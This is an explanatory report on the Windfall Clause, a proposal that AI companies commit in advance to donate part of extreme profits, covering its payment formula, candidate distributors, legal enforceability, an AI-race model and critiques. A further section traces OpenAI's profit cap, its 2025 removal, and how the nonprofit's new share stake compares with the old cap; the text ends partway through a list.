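# The Windfall Clause and Profit-Sharing Commitments by AI Companies

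## What the Windfall Clause proposes

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract under which an AI company promises to donate a share of its future profits if they become extremely large. The company makes the promise while such profits are still a remote possibility, and owes little or nothing unless they arrive. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed the idea in a short conference paper, *The Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in a longer report, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group at the University of Oxford.

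*The Windfall Clause: Distributing the Benefits of AI for the Common Good* considers a future in which AI systems take over most paid work and the income from that work goes to the shareholders of one or a few companies. Earlier technologies destroyed jobs too, but people found new ones because there were always tasks that machines could not do. If AI can do nearly every task more cheaply, those who lose their jobs through no fault of their own will have no new ones to move to. The industry may also tend toward monopoly. A company with more data builds better systems, and a system that learns in one field may carry its skills into others, so the largest company's lead keeps growing. Poor countries could fare worst, since cheap labor has been a common route into industry. O'Keefe and colleagues call a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible" and think that is enough to justify preparing for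 one.

The clause's moral premise comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which closes with a "common good principle." In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe paraphrased the principle as saying that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. The clause also takes its name from the book, as O'Keefe explained in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had liked the idea for a while but had not pursued it because they were unsure whether directors could legally promise to give away so much of their shareholders' money. O'Keefe, an intern there in the summer of 2018, took on the legal question, concluded that they could, and then developed the project.

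The conference paper describes the clause as an "ex ante" commitment to "donate" part of any "windfall." Ex ante (Latin for "beforehand") means that the clause takes effect before any AI company has a serious prospect of windfall profits. While those profits are improbable, the promise costs little in expectation. Once a company can see them coming, signing means giving up real money, so, according to the paper, companies would probably be less willing to sign. To donate means, roughly, to use the money for humanity broadly, with particular attention to any harm from the AI that earned it. A windfall is profit that no company could earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The 2020 report roughly defines this as annual profits of at least 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total economic output of all countries in a year.

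A company can meet one of those two definitions of a windfall without meeting the other. Fierce competition might keep profits modest for the companies behind a great breakthrough, and a company could in principle earn 1% of GWP without one. Still, only the profit threshold could work in a contract, because otherwise the parties would end up arguing in court over what counts as a breakthrough. The threshold also avoids the need to separate AI profits from the rest, because the formula in the 2020 report uses a company's whole consolidated profit before income tax.

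This report also refers to other arrangements for sending AI profits to the public. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a PBC. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes its stated benefit, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." A foundation is a nonprofit that holds assets, sometimes including a controlling stake in a business, and spends the income on its stated purposes. A profit cap limits the total return an investor may receive, and everything above the limit goes to a nonprofit. A Windfall Clause, in its basic form, adds a creditor to a company without changing its owners or its directors' duties.

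### How much a company would owe

A formula, the Windfall Function, sets the size of the debt. O’Keefe and colleagues wanted it to meet six requirements:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily work out what a signatory (a company that has agreed to the clause) owes and whether it has paid. Clear terms are also easier to enforce.
- Scale-sensitivity: the debt depends on the size of the world economy at the time, since a sum that looks like a windfall now might look ordinary after decades of fast growth.
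- Adequacy: the payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the clause.
- Pre-windfall commitment: a signatory pays small amounts as it approaches windfall profits. Early payments give everyone practice, and they make it harder for the company to claim later that it never meant to be bound.
- Incentive alignment: a company always keeps more by earning more, and its total debt never jumps at a threshold, so it has no reason to hold its profits down.
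- Competitiveness: signing does not cripple a company against rivals that have not signed, and it can still reinvest.

Any set of rates is a compromise between adequacy and competitiveness. *The Windfall Clause* offers one set as a proof of concept. Like income tax, it applies a higher rate to each successive slice of profit. In the table, *p* is the company's annual profits as a percentage of GWP.

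| Profits as a share of GWP (*p*) | Rate on profits within the bracket | Total owed, as a share of GWP |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 1% of (*p* − 0.1%) |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.009% + 20% of (*p* − 1%) |
| Above 10% | 50% | 1.809% + 50% of (*p* − 10%) |

A company whose profits equal 2% of GWP would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP. It would owe 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, which comes to 0.009% of GWP, and 20% of the remaining profits, which comes to 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of the company's profits.

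In the second worked example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, close to the median year by which surveyed AI researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task. An OECD forecast puts GWP that year at $268 trillion (both sums are in 2010 dollars), so the profits are a little under 1.9% of GWP. The company pays nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20% on the last $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). It owes $488.12 billion in total, more than all Americans together gave to charity in 2018.

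That figure depends on a forecast that may leave out the growth advanced AI would bring, a caveat that appears only in a footnote. If AI doubled GWP to $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion would be less than 1% of GWP, the 20% rate would never apply, and the company would owe only about $45 billion. Scale-sensitivity is meant to work this way, but it means the clause yields most when one company captures a large share of the world economy, and much less when AI enriches the whole economy along with the company.

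The 1% rate is about the share of pre-tax earnings that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives away, and the 20% rate is just below the 21% federal tax on American corporate income. Each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so the overall share a company gives away rises slowly. A company whose profits equaled a tenth of the world's economic output would still keep about 82% of them before tax. "The Windfall Clause" describes profits beyond that point as hard to imagine, because even with an unusually high profit margin of 20%, the company would need at least half of all the revenue in the world.

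Existing companies are nowhere near these levels. GWP in 2018 was $85.8 trillion, so the free bracket ended at $85.8 billion of profit. O’Keefe and colleagues found only one company above that line, the state-owned oil producer Saudi Aramco, with about $111 billion. The function would have charged it 1% of the excess, roughly $250 million. Apple, the most profitable technology company that year, made $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing. (Both figures look like profit after tax, although the report defines profits as income before tax, so Aramco's debt on the report's own definition would have been larger.)

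The thresholds rise with the world economy. If GWP were $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. A company earning $150 billion before tax would owe $300 million, or 0.2% of its profits, and one earning $300 billion would owe $1.8 billion, or 0.6%. A company with profits below 1% of GWP would always owe less than 1% of them. The 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion of annual profit. For comparison, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, put the value of Anthropic earlier in 2026 at close to $1 trillion.

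### Who would receive the money

A signatory would owe the money to a distributor, the other party to the contract, which would spend the money or pass it on. O'Keefe and colleagues left the distributor's design open but named four criteria for judging possible designs.

Effectiveness means doing as much good as possible with each dollar or, on a narrower reading, repairing the harm that AI itself causes. Either way, someone has to decide whether to divide the money equally among countries or among people, and whether poorer countries should get more. Accountability means keeping powerful people from steering the money toward their own ends. The suggested safeguards include written reasons for major decisions, approval of every transaction by two people, rewards for whistleblowers, and legal duties that outsiders can enforce. Legitimacy requires that the people the money is meant to help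 have some say in how it is used, perhaps by electing some of the decision-makers or by having the right to sue them. Firm buy-in means companies find the arrangement attractive enough to sign.

Buy-in is hard to reconcile with the other criteria. *The Windfall Clause* suggests that one way to secure it is to give companies some influence over the spending, but a main purpose of the clause is to reduce a few rich companies' control over the gains from AI. The paper accepts that the criteria will sometimes conflict and that a distributor will have to trade them off.

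An appendix to the 2020 report sketches three possible distributors. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a grant-maker run by experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, who would look for the projects that raise human welfare most per dollar. Most of the design is meant to prevent capture. Managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own. Several managers would have to agree to each grant, and the amount any one country could receive would be capped. The sketch also borrows a proposal by the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne that a charity's charter give a third party the right to monitor the managers and take them to court. Usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing funds, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so.

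Every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary of the Windfall Trust, and no experts would choose projects to fund. The trust could pay out cash or invest for later generations. Its trustees would owe beneficiaries the ordinary legal duties of trustees. There could be several trusts in different countries, so that if a government seized one, payments could go to another. The trust might also use its money to buy the company or its assets, which would return part of the pledged sum to investors and reduce the burden of signing.

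Dividing the money among everyone, however, leaves little for each person. In the 2060 example, $488 billion split among ten billion people is about $49 each for the year. That would matter to someone very poor, but it would not replace a lost wage anywhere. Elsewhere, the report argues against spending the whole windfall on a universal basic income, partly because the charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programs, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash.

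The third sketch, the AI for Good Fund, would fund the use of AI to advance the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a list of agreed aims such as ending hunger. Specialist teams, or "pods," would each take a domain such as health or infrastructure, and an oversight body would create, merge and close pods according to their results. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would share the seats on that body. This design gives signatories the most direct role of the three. A company could pay part of what it owed in kind, for example with its own AI systems, if a pod had asked for them.

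### What the authors left open

Almost every feature of the function could change. The rate could rise smoothly instead of in steps, though this would be less clear. The amount owed could depend on a company's market value, which managers cannot push down without angering shareholders, but a company might then owe money in a year without profits. O'Keefe and colleagues also considered setting lighter terms for companies that seem more likely to earn a windfall, because the same promise has a higher expected cost for them.

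Payment in shares is the most consequential variant. Once profits or market value crossed a set level, the company would issue new shares to a nonprofit, and existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. The company could, for example, give the nonprofit bonds at signing that convert into shares only if the windfall arrives. *The Windfall Clause* favors shares as an answer to the serious worry that investors might avoid signatories and put their money into rivals that can promise higher returns. If the nonprofit held ordinary shares, the company could still raise money by selling preferred shares with a prior claim on the profits. The nonprofit's shares would probably carry no votes, so this version too would transfer income but not control.

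In another variant, the company caps what each investor can receive and donates the rest, as OpenAI was then doing with a cap of one hundred times the investment for its first backers. (The 2020 report discloses that OpenAI helped fund it and employed O'Keefe by the time it came out.) The report also accepts that a well-designed global tax could replace the clause.

*The Windfall Clause* is unusually frank about its doubts. The paper is "not very confident that, all things considered, [the clause] ought to be adopted," and says the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably distorted the behavior of companies and investors. It expresses the hope that public debate about the clause would be useful even if the clause were rejected.

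### Whether any company has signed

No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe said in 2019 that the team had pitched the idea informally "at a few places" and that reactions were generally positive. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a major AI company would commit to one by 2025 at 1% (AABoyles, 2020, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*), and the question resolved as "no" in February 2025.

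AI companies have proposed other ways to share the gains from AI. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people. This was a public policy proposal and did not bind OpenAI. Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips report. The fund would be a limited-liability company within Anthropic, whereas a Windfall Clause would give an outside distributor a claim it could take to court.

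The pledged shares also have value at any level of success, whereas the illustrative Windfall Function requires almost nothing until profits are enormous and steeply increasing amounts after that. Ignoring taxes and later share issues, a 5% claim on profits is worth more than the function would collect until a company's annual profits reach about 1.3% of GWP.

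## Whether a company can bind itself by contract

The legal case for the Windfall Clause depends on the promise's expected cost when a company signs it. If that cost is small, directors can treat it like any other business expense. The harder problem arises if the company later owes hundreds of billions of dollars a year and does not want to pay.

### The cost of a remote promise

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the cost of the commitment using their example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes $488.12 billion. They assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching those earnings, and that it would then owe the same amount every year forever, but would otherwise owe nothing. They discounted the payments by 10% a year, about what internet software companies pay for capital. This gave the payments a present value of $64.9 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them had an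 expected cost of $649 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million in cash that year.

The calculation multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay. The usual method divides by 1.1, which shrinks distant payments more slowly:

1% × ($488.12 billion ÷ 1.1⁴¹ + $488.12 billion ÷ 1.1⁴² + …) ≈ $1.08 billion

That is about two and a half times Gilead's gift, though this compares a one-time cost with a single year's giving. The mistake matters much less than the guesses about the odds and the date.

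### Why directors could sign

A large share of major American corporations are incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the "business judgment rule." They defer to directors who reasonably believe that a decision serves the company, even if the benefit is intangible or uncertain. Charitable gifts must also be "reasonable," and Delaware courts take guidance from the federal tax code, which lets a corporation deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. Donations under the illustrative Windfall Function would pass that limit once profits exceeded about 1.9% of GWP.

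O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, as with stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were worth far less when the company granted them, though $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay for the Facebook of 2005. The few precedents on corporate gifts also support such a promise. In the one Delaware case on the size of a gift, the court approved a settlement that included a museum donation worth, by one side's estimate, at least 15% of the company's net income. American courts have struck down none of the handful of corporate gifts challenged in modern times.

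A shareholder who objected to a windfall commitment would probably have to sue long before any windfall arrived. Delaware courts generally allow three years from the signing of a contract for a claim that directors breached their duties by agreeing to it. In one case, shareholders challenged a ten-year shipping contract four years after it began. The court held that they were too late, because each payment under the contract did not count as a new wrong that restarted the period.

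The comparison with stock options applies only to when the clause is valued. A company grants options in exchange for the recipient's work, so a board would still have to say what the company gets in exchange for the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues list three benefits: goodwill among customers, an advantage in recruiting, and less risk that governments will impose heavy taxes or seize the company. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Such reputations usually rest on things a company is already doing, so a promise that may never cost anything would probably bring much smaller benefits.

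Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, once sought a similar political benefit. It made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalization, so in 1946 it offered the colonial government a check for social welfare, worth somewhere between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

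### What is left of the argument in 2026

Large AI profits look much more likely now than they did in 2020. Suppose a company signing today had a 10% chance of earning the same share of the world economy ten years from now as the company in the 2060 example. If GWP were $120 trillion, the company would owe about $219 billion a year. If the payments continued forever, the expected cost of signing would be about $93 billion at the same 10% discount rate, or close to a tenth of what Anthropic was worth earlier in 2026. The 10% chance is only a guess, but even a 1% chance would mean an expected cost of $9 billion.

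If windfall profits were imminent, a board could not pass off a promise to share them as ordinary corporate giving, and O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that signing might even breach directors' duties. The accounting would change too. A commenter on *FHI Report: The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe's forum post announcing the proposal, noted that international accounting rules do not require a company to disclose a liability it considers remote, but a leading AI company could hardly call this liability remote today.

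A startup with a tiny chance of a windfall can still argue that the clause costs it little, but its promise is also worth little. A leading company would have to justify the clause as a major expense, and would be wise to ask its shareholders first. They might approve, given that Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $50 billion at the same valuation.

### How sharing the prize could make a race safer

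Companies might also sign because a clause would make AI development less dangerous for everyone, themselves included. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tested this idea by adding a clause to a model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

Each company in the model has a capability, which is a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, every company gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, is how bad a company finds a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster).

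Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If the leader's capability is higher by *d* and its safety is *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *d* to the runner-up, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it stays behind as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. This means a leader can be perfectly safe if its advantage is at least *e*, but has to take some risk if its advantage is smaller.

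With two companies, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 0.5, the lead is smaller than 0.5 in about 44% of races. The average risk of disaster across all races is about 23%, and each company's expected payoff is about 0.58.

If both companies pledge the whole prize, what each gets no longer depends on who wins, so neither has a reason to cut corners, and the risk falls to zero. Each company's payoff is then 1 minus its donation enmity, which is how bad it finds the donation of the profits, from 0 (as good as keeping them) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Both companies gain by joining if their donation enmity is below about 0.42. Companies are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. With five companies, the risk without a clause is about 45%, and they would accept a donation enmity of up to 0.67, which means they would sign even if they liked the donations less than a rival's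 victory.

But the pledge has to be very large to reduce the risk much. With a donation enmity of 0.3, a pledge of 10%, roughly what the illustrative rates would take from profits equal to 2% of GWP, would lower the risk in the two-company case only from 23% to 21%. The model therefore supports a much stronger clause than the one in the 2020 report.

It also depends on some generous assumptions. There must be a single winner, who pays in full, and the clause must take effect only if every competitor joins. A disaster must hurt all companies equally, and it must be impossible to earn a windfall without risking disaster. The winner and losers must also take the same view of the donations.

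Bova and colleagues tried to support the assumption about payment. They found that companies often have even more reason to sign once they know each other's capabilities, and concluded that companies would have no incentive to leave in the middle of a race. This conclusion holds for a leader in a close race, who needs the clause to be safe. But a leader far ahead, who is the most likely to owe the money, is safe anyway and only loses money under the clause. In the two-company case with a donation enmity of 0.3, a leader that had pledged the whole prize would be better off without the clause in about 68% of races.

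### Loopholes and lawyers

In 2020, Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, raised the problem that a signatory might find a way out of the clause. Cullen O'Keefe published the critique with Leike's permission in *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike imagines a signatory with $11 trillion in annual profits, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. Even if the drafters had an extravagant budget of $10 million, the signatory could spend a million times as much to escape what they wrote.

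Leike doubts that any court has seen such a mismatch. In the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two activists over leaflets, the company reportedly spent several million dollars and the defendants about £30,000, a ratio of less than 1,000 to 1. The activists lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims.

The $10 trillion figure is too high for the clause as O'Keefe and colleagues sketched it, since no company would pay more to escape a debt than it owes. If gross world product were $120 trillion, a company earning $11 trillion would owe about $2 trillion that year. That is still almost 200,000 times the drafting budget, and a company that escaped the clause permanently would also avoid paying in later years.

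Brad West replied to Leike that once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, spending another trillion dollars does little to move a judge. The AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out that the beneficiaries would also have trillions at stake and could hire their own lawyers, if they could raise the money. O'Keefe was "not very sold" on Leike's critique for similar reasons. The worst arrangement would leave millions of individuals to sue separately. A single distributor would have the standing and the motive to sue, and the contract could make the company pay the distributor's legal fees. O'Keefe would also turn the debt into a tradable security, which would probably be easier to enforce.

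These replies answer the worry about a lopsided trial better than the worry about loopholes. A distributor can hire more lawyers in 2040, but it cannot go back and improve a contract from 2026. Much therefore depends on how many exits the drafters can close in advance, and O’Keefe and colleagues considered three:

- **Subsidiaries.** A company might book its profits in a sister company that never signed. The clause could bind the parent and count the profits of every company it owns.
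- **Dividends.** A company might pay its profits out to shareholders first. The law allows dividends only from what is left after a company's debts, and a binding clause creates a debt.
- **Asset sales.** A company might sell its AI to a buyer that is not bound. The sale price would count as profit, so selling for less than the AI is worth would leave shareholders worse off.

The answer on asset sales assumes that the price reflects what the AI is worth. Suppose a large shareholder privately believes that one division is about to produce a windfall. The company could sell the division to a company not bound by the clause in return for shares, then pass those shares on to its own shareholders. Outsiders would see a sale at a normal price, and the later profits would go to a company that owed nothing under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues did not claim to have ruled out every way of avoiding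 the obligation.

### What a court could order

The 2020 report argues that the promise would probably be binding. American courts often enforce pledges to charity even when the donor gets nothing in return, and a distributor could strengthen its position by taking on duties of its own, such as publicizing the company's gifts. But a binding contract may be worth little if the remedy for breaking it is weak. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, John Bridge, then a law student, concluded that courts applying English law might be unable to offer a satisfactory remedy, which could make the clause "practically unenforceable."

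Once the company has earned windfall profits and missed a payment, the distributor can sue for the money. An earlier breach, such as the sale of a promising division, is harder to remedy. English courts usually award damages, and a judge would have to set the amount by estimating the chance that the division would have produced a windfall. Courts ignore chances they consider too speculative, so a skeptical judge might award almost nothing. The company could then profit by breaking the promise and paying the damages.

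A court can instead order a company to do what it promised, but English judges have discretion over such orders and tend to refuse them if money would be an adequate substitute. They will not order a company to make a pure gift, or to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. They would be more likely to enforce a promise of unique shares than a promise of cash. Bridge also recommends banning particular maneuvers by name, because English courts read general duties of good faith narrowly. The clause may be easier to enforce under the law of an American state, which the parties could choose, because American contract law implies a duty of good faith.

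Competition law is a smaller concern. If AI companies publicly urged each other to sign, a British regulator might treat the clause as a coordinated restriction on competition. That would make the agreements void and expose the companies to fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Bridge thinks this is unlikely, but advises signatories not to promote the clause heavily or encourage rivals to join. That advice conflicts with both arguments for signing, because a company earns no goodwill from a promise nobody hears about, and the race model works only if every competitor joins.

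### Investment and control of the money

Larks, a pseudonymous critic who spent five years as an equity analyst, thinks the clause could do harm even if companies honored it. One objection is that it could discourage investment. In the discussion of *FHI Report*, Larks gives the example of a project that returns 20% before tax. A 25% tax and a 50% donation, both charged on the full profit, would leave the investor 5%, which is probably less than the company pays for its capital.

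However, the 50% rate in the illustrative function applies only to profits above 10% of GWP, or $12 trillion a year if GWP is $120 trillion. In the 20% bracket, the same project would return 11%, compared with 15% without the clause. That still exceeds the 10% cost of capital in O'Keefe's calculation, but a project that returns 15% before tax would yield 11.25% without the clause and 8.25% with it, so the company would probably drop it.

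O'Keefe conceded that the clause would discourage innovation to some extent, but thought the benefits probably outweighed this harm. When a company signs, a windfall is too remote to affect many of its decisions. Larks replied that a company can sign while the promise costs it little and later find its incentives badly distorted.

Larks also doubts that paying in shares would solve the problem. A company can issue shares to raise cash or use cash to buy back shares, so the form of payment barely changes what investors lose. Exempting new investors would protect them, but a startup could then sell so many exempt shares that the clause covered only about 1% of the company, and buy back the non-exempt shares. O'Keefe replied that the best approach was probably to issue very low-ranking shares at signing, when they are worth little, and hold them in trust.

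The second objection, made by Larks (2023) in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, is that the clause would in practice give executives control of a vast fund. A chief executive who owns a tenth of a company has a claim on a tenth of its profits. If the company donates half its profits, that claim shrinks to 5%, but the executive may now direct the donated half toward favored causes, including political ones. Someone already rich could prefer this. Rivals with opposing politics would then have more reason to race.

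Commenters on Larks's post objected that the distributors in the 2020 report are independent of the company. Larks replied that no company had set up a binding trust of this kind, and that management would have great influence over its design. The 2020 report's idea of giving signatories some influence over the spending partly supports this worry.

In the race model, the winner and losers find the donations equally good or bad, so a full pledge removes the reason to race. Larks instead expects the winner to value the fund almost like its own money and the losers to dread it. In the two-company case, with the whole prize pledged and the winner's donation enmity at 0, the risk of disaster stays at 23% if the loser minds the donations as much as it would mind the rival keeping the money (0.5). If the loser minds them more, at 0.8, the clause raises the risk to about 35%. Larks suggests that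 all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, perhaps by sending equal cash payments to everyone, so that the winner would have no say over the money.

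## OpenAI's cap on investors' returns and its removal

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a business that capped investors' returns, so that any excess would go to the nonprofit. The cap had much the same purpose as a Windfall Clause. In October 2025 OpenAI removed it and gave the nonprofit shares instead.

### The 2019 design

OpenAI (2019) called its new business, OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outdo people at most kinds of work, and expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still put its mission first. The cap limited how much investors and employees could make. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, a multiple OpenAI justified by the risk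 they were taking. If the company succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and employees.

A cap of 100 times the investment is very high. TechCrunch noted at the time that someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after receiving $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds, and negotiated each one with the investor. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the 100-times cap did not apply to its investment.

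The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects the little public information about the later caps. In 2021 chief executive Sam Altman said the cap was in "single digits now," apparently for new investors. In 2023 two publications reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. If the increases compounded, the cap would double about every four years and grow tenfold in about thirteen, and an investor whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would never get closer to it.

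The 2019 announcement allowed for such changes. Only board members with no financial stake could vote on payouts to investors, but OpenAI wrote that it "may update our implementation as the world changes."

### How a cap differs from a Windfall Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues, whose ties to OpenAI gave them a conflict of interest, cited its cap as a precedent for the Windfall Clause. They thought a cap would address inequality between individuals more directly than the Clause if a windfall went to a few lucky shareholders. But it would also create a class of shareholders who could never receive another dividend.

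A company's obligation under the clause depends on its annual profits relative to the world economy, while its obligation under a cap depends on how much each investor has already received. Suppose investors put in $10 billion with returns capped at 100 times that amount, or $1 trillion, and the company then makes $300 billion a year. If gross world product is $120 trillion, the company would owe $1.8 billion a year from the start under the illustrative Windfall Function. Under the cap, investors would receive the first $1 trillion and the nonprofit would receive everything after that.

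A cap also weakens whenever the company raises money, because the company must pay each new investor up to the cap before the nonprofit gets the excess. In October 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete put OpenAI's projected cash burn through 2029 at $115 billion. Raising that sum with returns capped at five times the investment would have added $575 billion to investors' claims.

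### How OpenAI removed the cap

News broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors soon pressed for a conversion too. The money they put in that year would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a more conventional company. According to Obsolete, OpenAI might have had to repay a total of $26.6 billion. Another $22.5 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank also depended on the restructuring.

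In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The plan did not mention the caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, cites press reports that the nonprofit would get about $30 billion in shares. That was 9% or 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations is used.

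The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, could have sued to stop the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control, but that everyone would hold ordinary stock. Altman wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not now that there were many strong competitors. He also said serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions.

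Altman's point about competition is reasonable, since each of several strong companies is less likely to make the enormous profits that the cap was meant to redirect. But investors lose nothing from a cap they never reach, so competition explains why the cap might matter less, not why OpenAI had to remove it. Obsolete infers that investors must have seen a real chance of reaching their caps, which is plausible but need not mean that they expected AGI. OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion to about $500 billion in the year to October 2025, and at that pace an investor with a single-digit cap could reach it through ordinary commercial success.

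OpenAI's need for money is a better argument for removing the cap, but critics dispute it too. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of its nonprofit governance. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, replied that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds. His reply is less convincing for investors with much lower caps. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* argues that even if new investors would not accept caps, OpenAI had no need to lift the caps on money it had already received. Mowshowitz also doubts that investors who had invested at valuations below $200 billion would have asked for refunds when the company was worth $500 billion.

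OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's planned stake had grown to more than $100 billion by September 2025. The attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for twenty concessions, most of them about control and safety. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, agreed to it, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. Elon Musk, an early backer who had left the board in 2018, was still suing to undo it. He had lost by June 2026, when OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, as Grinstein (2026) reported in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*.

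### What the nonprofit received

OpenAI Group's shares have no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of them, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Microsoft's share as roughly 27%, with the other 47% held by employees, former employees and other investors.

The foundation also got a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the foundation receives. The warrant is similar to the version of the Windfall Clause that pays in shares.

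OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers, so investors could not model how much it would dilute their holdings, PitchBook (2026) noted in mid-2026. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a valuation of $5 trillion. But $5 trillion is only ten times the 2025 valuation, so the share price would barely have reached the threshold. Either the payout rises sharply at the threshold or the report overstates it.

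A tax filing gives a better idea of the warrant's value. It put the foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and listed a further $26.8 billion in rights to shares, evidently the warrant, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If the equity was still 26% of the company, the warrant was worth about another 5%.

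### Comparing the cap with the stake

Let *V* be the total amount the company eventually yields to all its owners, and *C* the most that investors could receive under their caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would get *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *C*. With its new stake it gets 0.26*V*. The two are equal when

*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, or *V* = *C* ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35*C*

Above that point the nonprofit would do better with the cap. The table uses a *C* of $1 trillion, purely as an illustration.

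| Total yield (*V*) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake is worth more than the old claim if OpenAI is modestly successful, and far less if it is enormously successful. *V* is unknown in advance, so the old claim's value depends on the odds of each outcome. If the only possible outcomes were $0.5 trillion and $10 trillion, the old claim would be worth more on average as long as the chance of the larger one was above about 2%. At odds near that threshold, though, the nonprofit would most likely end up with nothing under the old claim.

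This leaves out several things, and they do not all favor the same side:

- **Dilution.** The foundation's 26% will shrink if the company issues new shares. At 20%, the break-even point falls to 1.25*C*. Under the old structure, though, new capped investors would have increased *C*.
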